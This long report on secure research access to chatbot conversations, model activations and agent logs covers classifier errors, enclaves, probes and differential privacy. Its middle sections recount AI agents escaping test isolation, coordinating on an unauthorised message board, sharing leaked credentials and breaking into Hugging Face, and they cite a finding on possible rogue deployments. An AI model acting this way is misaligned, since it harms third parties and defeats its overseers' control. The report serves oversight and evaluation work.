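The groups could not read any of the Claude conversations behind their results. If Claude misunderstood a researcher's question, it would give thousands of wrong answers, the system would sort them into clusters, and the researcher would receive a list of plausible categories with precise percentages.

Anthropic's staff removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions. They were probably right, but nobody outside the company, including Oxford, could check by reading the chats. Staff are also more likely to notice a mistake that produces strange categories than one that produces believable ones, so other faulty questions may have got through.

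Some of these errors come from forcing Claude to answer. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude might answer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because readers sit still. Likewise, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them.

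The next steps can exaggerate the fault. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to use severe language, so it may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Titles also tend to reflect the worst conversations in a cluster more than the typical ones. Anthropic therefore advises against using open clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed categories instead.

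Claude can still put conversations in the wrong fixed categories, and Stanford's checks could not rule this out. For each facet, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the team reworded the questions until all ten matched. That improvement shows how much wording matters, but ten conversations are too few to establish accuracy. If Claude answered a question correctly only 74% of the time, it would still get ten out of ten in about one test in 20. The real uncertainty is greater, because the team tested the final wording on the same conversations it had used to revise the questions.

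The team then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied. It measured this by normalised entropy:

H_norm = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

Here pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i, and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if all conversations fall into the same category and 1 if they are spread evenly across the categories. Four of the main facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores show that the questions sorted conversations into different categories, but not that they sorted them correctly, since labels assigned at random would score close to 1.

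The figure on high-stakes work has somewhat better evidence behind it. In answer to a separate yes-or-no question, a Claude model identified high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations, which matches the 12% of rated tasks once the unrated conversations are included. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one question's exact format. But the model answered both questions using similar definitions, so it could have made the same mistake twice.

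For the example study, false alarms could ruin the count. At the rates assumed earlier (one real case in a thousand, 90% of them caught, 10% of other conversations wrongly flagged), the classifier would flag about 10.1% of all conversations, a hundred times the true share. The team could try to correct for this with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

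With the right numbers, this gives the correct answer, (0.1008 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.001. But nobody is likely to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and if the team used 9.9% instead of 10%, its estimate would more than double, to 0.0022.

Using the chatbot's own model as the judge could also cause the study to miss the cases in which the chatbot did worst. A model that fails to detect a delusion may go along with it in the conversation and then fail to flag that conversation.

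### Ways to catch the errors

The easiest remedy is to let the model answer "none" or "not applicable", or to ask first whether the conversation contains the feature in question. Stanford did both. This removes many forced answers, but a model can still report a feature that is absent.

A labelled test set is a collection of conversations that people have already read and classified, so the team can run its question on the set and count the errors. The team could write some of these conversations itself and get others from donors. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), for example, uses full ChatGPT histories that people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated that February, after software had removed names and other identifying details. Full histories would be more useful than WildChat for studying beliefs that develop slowly, provided the donors' consent covered this use.

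A moderate-sized test set can show that a question is badly worded, but it can't measure a very low false-alarm rate. If one conversation in a thousand is a genuine case, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of ordinary conversations for half of its flags to be correct. At that rate, the team would need about 110,000 labelled ordinary conversations to observe 100 errors. It would learn more from the 200 flagged conversations it reads in stage 1, because they come from real traffic.

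Researchers can sometimes compare the model's answers with data from other sources. METR checked Claude's time estimates against how long developers had taken in an earlier study, and found a correlation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked automated labels of heavy users' conversations to the same users' survey answers, without anyone reading the chats.

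Neither method would work well for delusions. There is no outside record of who had one, and people who hold a false belief don't usually report it as false. Their satisfaction with the chatbot is a poor guide too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that risked distorting users' view of reality or pushing them to act against their own values. Anthropic reports that users tended to like these exchanges at the time but rate them poorly once they seemed to have acted on them.

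The remaining option is to read a small sample. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), published before the pilot's main runs, shows how useful this can be. Coding agents can start new sessions and write the opening message themselves, so software may mistake an agent's message for a person's. METR read 100 messages that its software had classed as human, all from its most advanced user, and found no obvious errors, which suggests an error rate below about 3% for that user. METR could not run the same check on Anthropic's data.

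Anthropic already lets some employees read users' conversations. Tamkin and colleagues relied on the 200 conversations that staff had read, and their tool can show authorised employees example conversations from a cluster. OpenSAFELY likewise depends on a few developers who can see the tables. A company could extend this access to outsiders by letting two researchers read perhaps 200 conversations from consenting users in a TRE, with a member of staff available but unable to change the researchers' labels. If it wanted fewer people to see the conversations, it could have independent clinicians read them and send the researchers only the error rates. The researchers would then know how often the classifier was wrong, but would find it harder to work out why.

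### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use

OpenAI used a different controlled setting for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's later paper. The researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, excluding users who had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18. Software removed personal details from the messages. A model then assigned each message to fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers saw only the categories.

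*How People Use ChatGPT* found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 1.9% of all messages were about relationships and personal reflection, which contradicted a popular claim that therapy and companionship were the main use of generative AI.

To compare people in different jobs, the team used a data clean room, a system that lets two organisations combine their data without either seeing the other's records. A vendor supplied job and education data for about 130,000 users. Before running an analysis, the researchers needed approval from a committee of six co-authors and then from the vendor, which allowed only results that covered at least 100 users. If the data included only 99 anaesthesiologists, for instance, the researchers could see results only for a larger group that included them, such as medical professionals.

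As with OpenSAFELY, researchers sent code to data they couldn't view. But six of the study's own authors approved the queries, whereas OpenSAFELY publishes its queries for anyone to inspect. OpenAI did publish most of its classification prompts, though not the one used to judge whether users were satisfied.

With fixed categories, researchers don't have to interpret titles that a model has made up, but they can't discover a problem that nobody thought to include. The labels may also be wrong. Chatterji and colleagues checked them against human judgements on WildChat, as Stanford did, so neither tested the labels directly on the conversations they were studying. The method would suit the example study poorly, because a chatbot might encourage a false belief over 50 messages, and a classifier that is given only the last few could miss how it began.

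### A setting for the example study

The example team should read its 2,000 conversations in a standard TRE and use a system like Anthropic Insights only to find and count them. To say what the company should fix, the team needs to know whether the chatbot introduced a false belief or merely failed to challenge one. Neither a cluster description nor a table of results could show this.

The team would write its classifier question with a "no signs" option and test it on invented and donated chats before the company ran it on real ones. As in OpenSAFELY, a public log would record every version of the question, so outsiders could see whether the team had kept changing the definition until it got a striking number, though the log could stay private until the team published to stop the company from preparing a response to each draft.

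The team would read the conversations, with names and addresses replaced, on a remote desktop with no internet connection. Two team members would label each conversation separately and then compare their answers. If each conversation took five minutes, this would take about 330 hours, and much of the reading would be distressing, so the team should limit how much anyone reads in a day. The company should also install an open-weight model from another developer in the workspace. The team could use it to search the permitted conversations for cases the company's model had missed, and include some of those in the 400 conversations it reads from below the threshold.

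The readers often could not tell whether a belief was false. A user who writes that a neighbour is poisoning them may be ill or may be telling the truth, and deleting names from the conversation removes some of the evidence. The team should therefore report signs of delusion rather than diagnoses, and keep a separate category for claims that could easily be true.

The team would also see each conversation on its own. A belief might develop over several weeks of separate chats, or in conversations with a rival's chatbot, and the sampled chat might show only the end of that process. The company could supply the same user's earlier chats, but the team would need to apply for them separately because they would reveal much more about one person. Even a full history would not show what the user did next, such as whether they stopped taking their medication or saw a doctor. To find out, the team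 would have to recruit people who agreed to be interviewed.

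## Opening model internals and agent logs to evaluators

A single leaked conversation can harm the person who wrote it, so the example team's workspace has to protect every record. Weights need a different kind of protection, because a thief has to take nearly all of them. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills 1,000 gigabytes, which nobody can memorise or photograph from a screen. Stealing it over a connection limited to one gigabyte a day would take almost three years. Technical secrets are harder to contain, because an evaluator who learns how a company trained its model could tell a rival in a sentence.

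The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, mapped these risks with support from Google. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. They rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm. The table gives their ratings for three kinds of access.

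| Risk | Sending prompts and reading answers | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Copying the company's methods | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model in real attacks | Medium | Medium | High |
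| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen passwords or keys | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after permission ends | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and most of the incidents they cite had nothing to do with outside evaluation. But in one, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, in February 2023. The full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta could not recall the copies. Most arrangements that companies and evaluators now use or propose therefore keep the weights on computers the company controls, or allow them to be moved only to a sealed computer.

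The ratings treat activations and weights alike because both count as "reading internals". This exaggerates the danger of a study that needs activations from only one layer, which reveal far less than a copy of the model would. RUSI's report also borrows the levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but defines them differently, moving selected activations from AL3 to AL2 and raw written reasoning from AL1 to AL2. A company and an evaluator could both agree to "AL2" and expect different access, so their agreement should list every item.

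Agent logs can expose other people as well as the company. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, AI agents escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and shared them with other agents. Logs like these may contain strangers' passwords, so before opening agent logs to evaluators, a company should search them for credentials and have the owners cancel any that still work. If an agent was working in a customer's files or email, its logs need the same permission and kind of workspace as private chats.

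### An interface that returns selected values

The research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed could supply activations without releasing the weights. A researcher would send a text and name the layer and tokens, and the company's server would run the model and return only the activations requested. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic service in the United States, already provides similar access to models with open weights.

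Even a few numbers can reveal something about the model's design. At its last step, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next:

s = W h

Here h is a list of d activations, s is a list of V scores, and W is a fixed table of V × d weights. V may be 200,000, but the lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways. Someone who collects slightly more than d lists can therefore work out d, the width of the model. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who queried a commercial language model to collect this kind of data and used it to steal part of the model.

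An interface that returns raw activations reveals the model's width, which is the length of each activation vector. If it returns two neighbouring layers, a researcher also gets the inputs and outputs of the step between them, which are ideal examples for training an imitation of that step. The company can avoid both problems by returning one layer, compressed to a fixed length.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend keys that expire automatically, an interface restricted to the agreed task, and a review of query patterns for signs of copying. Automatic expiry barely hinders an honest evaluator. Quotas are more likely to, because honest research can require as many queries as theft. If d is 8,192, about 8,200 full lists of scores would reveal it, but a benchmark with 10,000 questions requires more queries than that. The company would do better to limit what each answer contains, for example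 by returning only the probabilities of the words under test.

A company needs to review some record of queries to detect theft, but evaluators often need to keep the text of their questions secret from the company. A company that has seen a test could train its next model to pass it, perhaps by accident if the questions end up in its training data.

### Raw reasoning and inside information from four companies

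For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

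METR concluded that a company's own agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't make it hard to shut down.

An interface that limits which numbers an evaluator gets can't control what happens to a confidential briefing. METR held secrets from four competing companies at once, which is what worries companies about evaluators who move between them. It wrote a separate private report for each company, and each company approved which of its own non-public facts METR could publish. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

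Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without public notice. That probably made it easier for four rivals to join, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

### Six days at OpenAI

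Evaluators can also work on a company's premises, using its machines and questioning its staff. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and the terms of their work. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

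On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's plans to prevent another.

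OpenAI also set the period the investigators studied, 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training on 12 May, before that period, and agents gained control of part of its infrastructure on 19 July, after it. The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their remit did not include how training had produced this behaviour.

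The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they listed the gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit it gave them a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 unredacted transcripts with raw reasoning.

The extra transcripts changed their understanding of the attack. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. To test whether the larger set was complete, they chose 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they judged that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Any evaluator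 who depends on a company to select the records should ask for a second source to check them against, such as the message board in this case.

The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put the datasets together. Being able to ask staff informal questions like these is a major advantage of working on site, because someone who receives only a file may never find out what the company left out of it.

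The amount of computing power mattered almost as much as the number of records. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. If the average transcript had been five million tokens long, reading all 1,300 once would have taken about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. With two days on site, the limit determines how many follow-up questions a team can ask. The computing would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit of the lightest grade.

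GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice of independent reader because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. It also made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two datasets. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. An open-weight model from another developer, as in the example team's workspace, would give evaluators a second reading to compare.

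The biggest restriction was that the investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators conducting a full inquiry need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

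OpenAI had good reason to cut off access to a model that had just broken into another company's systems. Without the model, though, investigators can read what the agents did but can't test what would have made them stop. As a compromise, OpenAI could have let investigators send the model single prompts on a machine with no network connection or tools. They could then have replayed the moment when an agent decided to join the attack, changed one detail, and seen whether it decided differently.

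OpenAI says in its technical report that the inquiry informed its analysis. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their findings are useful evidence about the agents but don't confirm the company's wider account.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which two parties can combine code and data without seeing each other's. An evaluator could use one to test a closed model without showing the company its questions, and the company wouldn't have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works. Leaving out some technical detail, the process has six steps:

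1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine one.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary second key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The owner of the building and the machine can't read the contents.
3. As each piece of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
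4. The company and the evaluator each send the enclave a random number. It returns a signed report containing the fingerprints and that number, which shows that the report is new. This is remote attestation, or proof of which code is running.
5. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has agreed to trust. If they match, the company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
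6. Once both sides have approved the code for the test, the enclave runs it, sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them, and shuts down.

Attestation proves which code is running, but somebody still has to check that the code is safe. Attestation would succeed even if the code copied the evaluator's questions to an outside address. Both sides therefore need to inspect the code, but a company may refuse to reveal all of it because the program that runs its model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the company black out those parts. Software would then confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding lists of numbers, which can't send anything out of the enclave.

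Engineers can also make mistakes when they set up an enclave. Meta uses enclaves to let WhatsApp's AI summarise private messages that Meta isn't supposed to see. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in this system, including eight high-severity ones that could have let attackers get round its privacy guarantees. A company that offers evaluators an enclave should have outside security specialists examine it first.

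**AVERI's test of a Google model.** On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method to test a company's closed model with another organisation's secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute among the partners. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's institute then ran its own questions about harmful content in a local context.

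Neither evaluator could see the weights, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that handled both sides' approvals. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public dataset. The 2026 pilot was an advance because both sides had confidential material to protect.

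However, the pilot was a benchmark test of one model, which is much narrower than an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI had black-box access, meaning it saw only the model's answers, and it learned nothing from the pilot about how the company manages risk. Trask and colleagues describe the method in detail but report no safety scores for the model.

They also acknowledge the pilot's technical weaknesses. Rewriting Google's software to use only public components would have taken too much work, so some of its code was neither inspected nor included on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to check that its fingerprint matched. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

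An enclave normally protects its users because the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to spy on them. In this pilot, Google both provided the cloud and owned the model, so it helped to certify that AVERI's questions were hidden from Google itself. There is no sign that Google looked at them, and doing so would have been difficult. A stronger version would use a cloud provider with no stake in the result and an independent service to verify the report. The model's owner would then have to let its encrypted weights onto another company's machines, which it may be even less willing to do.

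Model size is another obstacle. The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the enclave would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. Trask and colleagues list this as future work. They report that the enclave slows computing by less than 5% and that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware. The American standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' material, which could eventually lead to standard agreements and reusable code.

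### Activations for the example study

The example team has read its 200 approved conversations and labelled 100 as showing genuine signs of delusion and 100 as false alarms. The company can now test whether the model's internal activity differed between the two groups, without letting the text leave the workspace or giving the team the model's weights.

The committee approved a summary of 256 numbers for each conversation. At 16 bits per number, a summary takes up 512 bytes, enough space for about 500 characters of plain text. An honest program wouldn't use it that way, but a dishonest one could smuggle out a paragraph of somebody's chat. The team can avoid this risk by sending its probe to the activations and getting back only the probe's scores:

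1. The team writes its code and tests it on an open-weight model. The company reviews the code, and both sides approve a final version.
2. The company runs the code on invented and donated chats. It trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The probe stays on the company's servers, because its length would reveal the width of the model, and the team sees only how well it performed.
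3. If the probe works, the software fetches the 200 real conversations and feeds each one through the version of the model that wrote the replies, with the original system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model).
4. At each token of the chosen reply, the probe turns the layer's activations into a score between 0 and 1. The software keeps the average score and the highest one, then deletes the activations.
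5. The scores arrive in the team's workspace under study numbers. The team matches them with its labels and calculates the AUROC there.

In step 3, the software gives the model the recorded reply instead of having it generate a new one. Because the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, one pass reproduces what the model computed at the time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If the company left out the system prompt or any saved memories about the user that the model was given, the activations would differ from the original ones.

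The probe works as follows. If h_t is the list of activations at token t, the score is

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h_t + b))

where training sets the list of weights w and the number b. The team needs both the average and the highest score because each can mislead. If the model registers the user's illness at only 4 tokens in a reply of 400, averaging will almost erase the signal. The highest score would catch it, but that score also tends to rise with length, simply because a long reply gives the probe more chances to produce a high one by accident. The team should therefore compare replies of similar length.

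For 200 conversations, the team would receive 400 scores. Rounded to two decimal places, a score can take only 101 values, too few to encode a sentence. If the layer were 8,192 numbers wide and each reply had 400 tokens, the raw activations would come to about 655 million numbers, and someone with access to the model could turn them back into text. The same method would produce 1,000 scores for all 500 conversations in the original request. If the scores were hard to interpret, the team could still ask to study the compressed summaries inside the workspace.

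This would take very little computing. If a conversation averages 5,000 tokens, 200 conversations contain a million tokens, about as many as one short transcript from the Hugging Face inquiry. Most of the cost would be paying engineers to review the code and connect it to the company's systems.

The team also needs to know that the company used the right model. An enclave could prove that the agreed code had run, though it isn't needed for secrecy, because the company already holds both the chats and the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar system, which runs open-weight models inside an enclave on a single Nvidia chip and uses a model from a different developer to monitor them. To prove which model had run, the company would have to record a fingerprint of the weights when it received the team's application, and the enclave would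 include the fingerprint of the weights it loaded in its report.

If the chatbot's model is too big for an enclave, the team could have the software report the probability the model assigns to the chatbot's recorded replies. A different version of the model would usually assign them a lower probability. This check would catch an engineer's mistake in loading the wrong file, but not deliberate cheating by the company, because the company would control the machine that produced the figures.

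A high AUROC would show that the model's activations distinguish genuine cases from false alarms, but not that this information affects its replies. To test that, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the signal while the model is running and see whether the reply changes. Hurel and colleagues class this as changing the model's internals, the access they consider riskiest, alongside permanent changes to the weights. But an edit to activations disappears when the run ends, and no customer would talk to the edited model. The team could do the experiment through the same interface using invented chats, since users who agreed to have their chats re-run didn't agree to have an altered model write new replies to those chats.

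## Checking results before they leave

The example team can't take conversations or activations out of its workspace, but it will want to release tables of counts, charts, its probe's AUROC and descriptions of how the chatbot behaves. A checker can easily spot a name in a table, but private information is harder to spot in results that look harmless.

### How a table can expose one person

Small numbers are the most obvious risk, and hiding them often isn't enough. Suppose a company reports that users showed low frustration in 70% of 100 conversations and medium frustration in 29%, and leaves out the third category because it is too small. Readers can subtract to find that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic, which gives this example in the privacy rules for its pilot, doesn't count this disclosure as a harm by itself, because readers still don't know whose conversation it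 was. That is reasonable for frustration, but would be less so if the categories measured the severity of a delusion and the group was small enough for its members to know one another.

The remainder can be worked out exactly only because the group is so small. In a group of 1,000 conversations, the same rounded percentages would leave a remainder of anywhere from 2 to 20 conversations.

Readers can also subtract one table from another. Suppose the example team reports that 64 users in Malta had at least one conversation flagged for signs of delusion. A second table elsewhere in the paper covers only users in Malta under 80 and gives 63. Both numbers would pass a rule that every count must include at least 50 people. But 64 − 63 = 1, so one user aged 80 or over was flagged. A relative who knows of only one chatbot user that old in Malta will conclude that the company detected signs of mental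 illness in that person. The exposure would be no less harmful if the flag were a false alarm.

Publishing the same count twice can also reveal information about one person. If a user withdraws from research and the company recalculates the total without their chats, anyone who knows about the withdrawal can infer from a drop from 64 to 63 that this user had been flagged. The team should therefore decide on its tables in advance and publish them once.

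The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publicly reports that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

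A large count can expose people if everyone in it shares a characteristic. In another of the EDPB's examples, a manager sees only how many team members chose each answer in a staff survey. If everybody replied and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that each of them rated it 3 or lower.

Results can also expose someone when a reader combines them with outside information. The EDPB describes a chart of diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows those three details about a neighbour, and that the neighbour took part, may be able to read the diagnosis from the chart.

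Finally, descriptions can repeat distinctive words from the original conversations. A summary such as "users who believe a lighthouse is sending them messages" might cover 60 people but contain a phrase that only one of them used.

### Minimum counts, suppression and rounding

The simplest defence is to publish nothing about groups below a minimum size. Google set the minimum at 50 conversations in a recent study of image generation, and OpenAI set it at 100 users for its clean room. Counting users is safer, because one person could have written all 50 conversations.

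If a checker removes a small number from a table that has a total, they usually have to remove a second number so that nobody can calculate the first. In the frustration example, the company could hide both "medium" and "high", or merge them into one category of 30%. Merging is usually better because readers lose less information.

Rounding makes subtraction harder. The two Maltese counts become 60 when rounded to the nearest 10, so the difference disappears. But true counts of 65 and 64 would have become 70 and 60, and a reader could then tell that at least one user aged 80 or over had been flagged, though not how many.

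All three methods work best when the checker knows every table already published from the same data. A checker who sees only the current request will miss what the difference between the new table and an earlier one could reveal about a user. The company should keep a register of releases and use software to compare each new count with the old ones. Anthropic reduces this problem by drawing a new random sample for each study, since a difference between two samples reveals little about any one user.

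### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person's record, whatever else a reader knows. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain record and the other doesn't. A method M of producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

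Here P is probability, and ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. When ε is close to 0, the results are almost equally likely with or without the record, so they reveal almost nothing about it. Some versions add a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows the guarantee to fail on rare occasions.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If one record can change the count by at most 1, the noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−εt). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives t = ln 20 / ε, so the noise is within about 3 / ε of zero 95% of the time.

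| Privacy budget ε | Most that one record can multiply the chance of a result (e^ε) | Range of the noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | ±75 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | ±30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | ±3 |
| 25 | 72 billion | ±0.1 |

With ε = 0.1 for each of the Maltese counts, the company might publish 71 and 49 instead of 64 and 63. Subtracting those wouldn't expose a single user, but the counts would be too inaccurate to show much about Malta. The added noise would barely affect the study's main count. If the classifier flagged 90,000 of 890,000 conversations, an error of 30 would be far smaller than the error from false alarms.

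The budgets for separate answers add up. If the company answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the answers to cancel most of the noise, and the total budget would be 100 × 0.1 = 10. The company therefore has to set a total budget for the whole study and stop answering questions once the team has used it.

Google has used this method on real conversations. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that does much the same job as Anthropic Insights but adds noise when it groups and counts conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied the system to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total budget of at most 0.04. They still obtained about 800 groups, with titles as specific as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". But the noise prevented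 precise comparisons on some measures, such as prompt length across categories.

Their guarantee covers one conversation at a time. For someone with 200 conversations in the data, the combined guarantee could be as weak as ε = 200 × 0.04 = 8, which allows a factor of about 3,000. This matters for the example study because a person with a growing delusion may talk to the chatbot every day. The company should set the budget per user and limit how many conversations each user contributes, even though that adds noise or discards data.

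### Tests of anonymity

Regulators have their own tests of whether results are safe to release. The EDPB adopted its draft in July 2026 for public consultation, and it has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that belongs to only one person.
- **No Linkage.** As the law firm William Fry summarises it, nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset.
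- **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific to one person and meaningful, which means that it could affect that person and depends on their data.

Data that meet all three are anonymous, so the GDPR no longer applies to them. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but need further analysis. The Maltese tables would probably fail the third, because the relative's conclusion depends on one user's record. By contrast, if a study found that people who chat late at night are more likely to show signs of delusion, a reader might suspect delusion in a friend who does so. The suspicion would come from a general pattern, and the friend might not even be in the data.

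The EDPB suggests telling these cases apart by checking whether someone could draw the same conclusion from results produced without the person's record. Differential privacy quantifies almost the same comparison.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. In Anthropic's summary, this is a competent person who wants to do so and will use any publicly available resource. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB's draft warns organisations against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change. In practice, both approaches require a checker to assume that somebody will try to identify people.

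However, a competent person can now re-identify people more easily. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification further, and recommends that organisations reassess their anonymised data from time to time. Reassessment does little for results that are already public, because the company can't recall every copy. A checker should therefore leave a safety margin for future models that are better at re-identification.

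### Re-identification by language models

In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to use. The company had replaced each customer's name with a number. Within days, reporters at The New York Times identified a woman in Georgia from her searches for local services and for people who shared her surname. *AgentDoxx* (2026), on re-identifying people from anonymised text with web search, cites a TechCrunch report that described "massive amounts of private data" in the release.

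The reporters had to read the searches and follow up the clues themselves, but language models can now do much of this work. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work and had a model search the web for each work. The model correctly identified six of the works, including some single-authored theses. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

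Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson told Northeastern University (2026) that participants knew their answers would be public. Consent makes the release easier to defend, but Li points out that an interviewer's script for another group in the study included an assurance that answers wouldn't be "personally attributed to you". A participant could easily have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

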